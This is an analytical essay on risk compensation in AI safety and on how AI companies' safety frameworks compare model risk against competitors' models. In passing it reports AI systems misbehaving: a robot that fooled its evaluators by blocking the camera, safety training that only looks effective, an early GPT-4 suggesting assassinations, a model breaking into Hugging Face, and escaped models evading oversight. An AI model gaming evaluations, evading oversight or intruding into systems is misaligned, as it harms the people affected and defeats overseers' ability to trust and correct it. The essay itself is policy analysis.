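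Unlike Trammell's model, this one doesn't require the developer to build anything more capable, only to release a system it would otherwise have withheld. Guest and his co-authors add that the problem can arise when a developer decides whether to start or continue training, since a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before its release. Regulators could make the same mistake if they approve a system that is only moderately safe.

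A developer can also enter the valley by accident if it thinks its system is safer than it is. Guest and colleagues give the example of a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Safety training that only makes a model look well behaved could similarly lead a cautious company to release the model.

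They still call alignment research extremely valuable, and to reduce the danger they would change who decides on a release and what the decision-maker stands to lose. For example, a government could require a licence for risky systems and refuse it when the risk to the public is too high. Developers could also promise to share extremely high profits, so that they have less to gain from risking other people's lives.

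Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, saying he would probably stop research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. He compared alignment research to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal because the engines were cheaper to run. He would keep research that removes dangerous abilities from models, which is part of his own work.

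Casper said it was completely plausible that this paradox already applies to AI, but he offered no measurements. The paradox requires developers to add more risk than the safety technique removes. If a technique halves the risk from each deployed system, total risk rises only if developers more than double the number of equally dangerous systems they deploy, or make each system much more dangerous.

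### Have better safeguards led to riskier releases?

There is good evidence that safeguards affect which models companies release, but not that the releases have been riskier overall. Trammell suggests that RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. This is plausible, but RLHF also makes models more useful, so companies might have released them for that reason alone.

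An early, helpful-only version of GPT-4 is a clearer example. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some of them. Guest and colleagues note that nobody thinks OpenAI meant to release this version. OpenAI therefore probably needed the later safety training to release GPT-4.

Companies now say openly that some releases depend on safeguards, as with OpenAI's rule for "High"-capability models and the extra classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models. In both cases, better safeguards let more people use a more capable model.

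The argument for risk compensation also requires that the public face more risk from the new model with its safeguards than from whatever the company would otherwise have offered. For Fable 5, the alternative might be an older Claude model with weaker abilities and different safeguards, and Fable 5 could easily be the safer of the two. Trammell knew of no estimate of risk compensation for catastrophic risks when he wrote his post, and release policies alone can't provide one.

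A strict limit on risk would stop safety work from backfiring, but it could also stop it from reducing the risk. Suppose a developer always ships the most capable model that keeps the chance of survival at 95%. In Trammell's formula, that means choosing $C$ to be about 5% of $S$. If safety work doubles, so does capability, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 5%. Real company policies are much less precise, but a company that ships whenever a model meets a fixed safety standard will behave similarly.

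Any response may also take time. A developer that finds a better safety technique a month before a release can make that model safer, but probably doesn't have time to make the model much more capable. The extra capability arrives with a later model, so someone who checked the results soon after the technique came into use would see only the safety benefit.

### What the paired experiment misses

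Trammell's example with $k = 1$ shows how badly a paired experiment can mislead. Suppose a technique doubles $S$ from 2 to 4, and the developer responds by raising $C$ from 1 to 3. An experimenter could test the technique on either model.

| Model | Survival without the technique | Survival with the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, $C = 1$ | 61% | 78% |
| New model, $C = 3$ | 22% | 47% |

The technique makes both models safer, and it more than doubles the chance of surviving the new one. But without the technique, the developer would have shipped the old model, and with it, the developer ships the new one. The chance of survival therefore falls from 61% to 47%. Neither paired experiment shows this drop, which appears only when comparing the new model with the technique to the old model without it.

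The paired result is still a good guide to the overall effect when something other than safety determines what the developer ships, such as a shortage of computing power or a fixed launch date. It is least reliable when the developer is holding back a more capable model because of the danger that the technique reduces.

A developer that records in advance what it would ship if a technique failed could also record what it would do if the technique worked, such as shipping a more capable model, offering the model to more people or removing another safeguard. If it promises to do none of these things for six months, the paired experiment gives a fair estimate of the technique's benefit over that period. If it plans to release a more capable model as soon as the technique works, it should measure that model's risk.

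## Should a developer measure its risk against a competitor's model instead?

A model's risk, like its cost, can look large or small depending on what the developer compares it with. AI companies increasingly focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a stated baseline, instead of absolute risk, its total risk. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on how likely they are. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the London nonprofit GovAI, describes four baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model.

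Suppose that 30% of untrained people can break into a test network with a new model's help. How much risk that figure represents depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Success rate | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled people without AI | 25% | 5 points |
| Untrained people with the best model of 2023 | 4% | 26 points |
| Untrained people with the company's previous model | 20% | 10 points |
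| Untrained people with a competitor's model | 29% | 1 point |

All four results are correct, but a company that wants to release the model has an obvious reason to prefer the last one.

Some baselines also move over time. The best model of 2023 is fixed, so a company that uses it as its baseline counts all the risk added since then. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold of this kind for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of rare specialists whom it would otherwise have to recruit, for example if it had only the AI of 2023. A company that compares each model with its predecessor measures only the latest step, so five increases of 10 points never show up as an increase of 50. A competitor's model can change at any time, and the company has no control over it.

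### The competitor clauses of 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks explaining how they will manage the most serious risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that risk relative to competitors' models was mentioned in at least six of these frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. This count includes implicit references. Amazon, for example, compares its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, a baseline that may include other companies' models.

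Anthropic's clause was very narrow at first. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it broadened the clause to say it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

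OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, explaining in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that adjusting them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

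Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a more specific one about security against model theft. Under it, DeepMind might lower its recommended security level for a model whose abilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

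Meta built this comparison into its definition of a "critical" model, which a model meets only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Under a literal reading of this definition, two companies with equally dangerous models could each conclude that its own was not critical because the other one existed. Williams and colleagues point out that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

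### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

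Anthropic justifies this much as it argues against pausing alone, by saying that the least careful developers "would set the pace". It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, regardless of what competitors do. Such classifiers now need very little extra computing, so this plan is fairly easy to carry out. Delaying a model is much more expensive, and Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what its competitors do.

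| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
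| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The old policy started from a strict requirement and allowed Anthropic to relax it if a competitor was careless. Under the new one, Anthropic takes on the strictest requirements only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. If Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, it now has no commitment to delay, whereas the old policy would have required it to keep its safeguards because it couldn't show that the exception applied. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

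These commitments may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which also defines a "highly capable" model under its terms. Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

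The policy might not require Anthropic to delay, even with a highly capable model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after Fable's release, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. It may also lack strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Anthropic is still free to pause under the policy, and it chose to delay pre-training its next model that month.

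Anthropic also added a check on its own use of marginal-risk arguments. If it thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to other developers, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

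OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) had described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI points to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities. Both concerned OpenAI's own models, not a competitor's safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable reinforcement learning runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need.

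The old framework was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity abilities and required stronger safeguards for it. OpenAI can keep, tighten or drop its competitor clause in the rewrite.

### The case for matching a careless rival

Suppose 1,000 criminals want to use AI for a cyberattack. Of these, 400 would first try a developer's model and 600 would first try a rival's equally capable model, which has no safeguards. Anyone who uses a model without safeguards has a 10% chance of success. If the developer's model has no safeguards either, about 100 attacks succeed.

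Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that always work. A share $s$ of the 400 criminals it blocks switch to the rival's model and the rest give up. The safeguards therefore prevent

$$0.1 \times 400 \times (1 - s) = 40\,(1 - s)$$

attacks. If 95% of the blocked criminals switch, the safeguards prevent only two attacks out of 100. If they cost the developer $50 million a year, that is $25 million for each attack prevented, and the money might do more good elsewhere.

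The companies' frameworks don't mention competitive disadvantage as a reason for their clauses, but Williams and colleagues suggest that it may be one.

The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A thief has little reason to steal a model if an equally capable one is free to download, so expensive protection against theft achieves little. Google DeepMind's clause covers a similar situation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also appears to let companies compare their security risks with those of open models, though it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safety risks.

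### Three judgements a developer has to get right

Before lowering its safeguards, a developer has to judge how capable the rival's model is, how good the rival's safeguards are, and how the change would affect the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would make any of these judgments.

Companies have trouble judging even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had established whether the model needed them. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. To judge a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which may be based on different methods or exaggerate the model's abilities. If the developer overestimates the rival's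 model, it may weaken its own safeguards because it wrongly believes the danger already exists.

The rival's safeguards are even harder to judge, because companies keep some of them secret. An outsider can send a model dangerous requests and count how many it answers, as Bowen and colleagues did with questions about chemical weapons. But that test wouldn't reveal whether the company later reviews suspicious conversations and bans the users. Two companies can also get equally good results with different methods, so a missing filter doesn't prove that the rival's model is less safe. Cooperation between developers would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models.

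An error in any of these judgements can make the decision wrong. If a developer has an 80% chance of getting each one right, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. In practice the errors may not be independent, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate its rival's abilities and underestimate its rival's safeguards.

The first two judgements are much easier when a model has open weights, because anyone can test it thoroughly and users can often remove its safeguards. The effect on total risk still depends on what people do when another company's model refuses to help them.

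In the cyberattack example, that effect depends heavily on $s$, the share of blocked criminals who switch. Some criminals may not know that the rival's model is dangerous, or may not be able to run it. If only half of them switch, the safeguards prevent 20 attacks instead of two, at a cost of $2.5 million each. Two unprotected models may also be more useful together than either alone. If all 1,000 criminals used both, and this raised their chance of success from 10% to 15%, they would carry out 150 attacks, compared with 98 if the developer's safeguards were in place and 95% of blocked criminals switched.

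### Harms that grow with the number of users

The case for matching a rival assumes that people who want to cause harm will find a way. That argument doesn't work for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or making a user's mental illness worse. A user who gets safe advice from one company's model has no reason to look for dangerous advice from another's.

Suppose a developer and its rival each have 10 million users. A model without safeguards seriously harms one user in a million each year, and safeguards reduce this to one in 10 million. If only the developer has safeguards, its model harms one person and the rival's harms ten, for a total of 11. If the developer drops its safeguards because the rival has none, the total rises to 20.

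OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would not help much here. A developer whose model harmed nine people a year would be more protective than a rival whose model harmed ten, but together the two models would harm 19. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase matters much more, and a company that applied it honestly could rarely use the clause for accidents.

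As long as the total number of users stays the same, a developer can't reduce accidents by making its product as dangerous as a rival's. This holds even if, as the developer might object, strict safeguards drive its customers to the more dangerous product. If half of them left, the rival's model would harm 15 people and the developer's would harm an average of 0.5, for a total of 15.5, which is still fewer than 20.

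Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developers' oversight, poses a similar problem because each risky model adds its own chance of a disaster. Williams and colleagues think the danger could be even greater if several escaped models exchanged code or made each other's behaviour more harmful.

### Small concessions and a single defector

Safety standards could still fall even if every company judged the risks correctly. Suppose companies consider a 5% increase in total risk too small to matter. After 15 such increases across the industry, the risk has more than doubled. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, and nobody may be keeping track of the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to this sort of "risk creep".

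Standards can also fall suddenly. If each company measures itself against its least careful competitor, one company that abandons its safeguards allows all the others to weaken theirs. Suppose every company blocks 95% of dangerous requests until one of them drops to 50%. The others could drop to 51% and still block more than it does. They would then let through 49% of dangerous requests instead of 5%, almost ten times as many.

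Companies that keep a promise to stay more protective than their competitors can't take turns undercutting each other, so standards fall only as far as a company outside the arrangement lowers them. But companies don't all follow the same rules. Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold. If it released a model with weaker safeguards because of the benefits, a company that considers only risk could treat that release as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

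Courts have dealt with a similar excuse. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have made the worker ill anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable. An AI company that lowers its safeguards might also find it hard to claim that a danger was unforeseeable, because it had already built protections against it.

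### At least as good as the state of the art

Other industries use marginal risk too, but they rarely take a less safe competitor as the baseline. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If an existing railway signalling system causes two serious accidents per billion journeys, a new one can't cause three, even if another country still uses one that causes eight. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

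GAMAB is also an external comparison, but it raises standards, because each safer system becomes part of the state of the art that later systems must at least match. Standards can fall if a clause lets companies match a careless competitor. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguard is more like GAMAB, although Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a release until it succeeds.

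The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to railways, which have long accident records, because a new model may have abilities that no earlier one had. If a model is twice as good at cyberattacks as its predecessor, the same safeguards may not keep it as safe. The state of the art might also be too dangerous to serve as a standard.

Biosecurity is a closer parallel to the AI companies' reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add fairly little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, so a careless one can't lower the standard for all the others.

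### The developer's own safer option

Suppose a developer's safe design would cause four serious incidents a year, and its unconstrained alternative would cause 20. A rival's model causes six a year, but then the rival removes its safeguards and the number rises to 25.

| Comparison | Before the rival's change | After the rival's change |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained alternative minus rival's model | +14 | −5 |
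| Unconstrained alternative minus safe design | +16 | +16 |

The unconstrained alternative was much more dangerous than the rival's model and is now slightly safer than it, although the alternative itself has not changed. It still causes 16 more incidents a year than the safe design.

For misuse, 16 may be too high an estimate of what the safe design prevents, since some of the criminals it blocks will use the rival's model instead. A manager still needs to compare the design with the rival's model to see the commercial pressure from the rival. But a manager who also measures risk that way is treating the rival's carelessness as both the reason for dropping the safeguards and the evidence that dropping them is harmless.

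The developer's own safer option is a steadier baseline because a rival can't make it more dangerous. But the developer still chooses the baseline, so it should record the safe design and its expected risk before the rival releases its model.

Both figures would fit naturally in the risk reports that Anthropic's board must approve. Anthropic already has to describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. If it also estimated the risk of the same model with the strictest safeguards it could have used, the board would see how much extra risk Anthropic was accepting because of competition.
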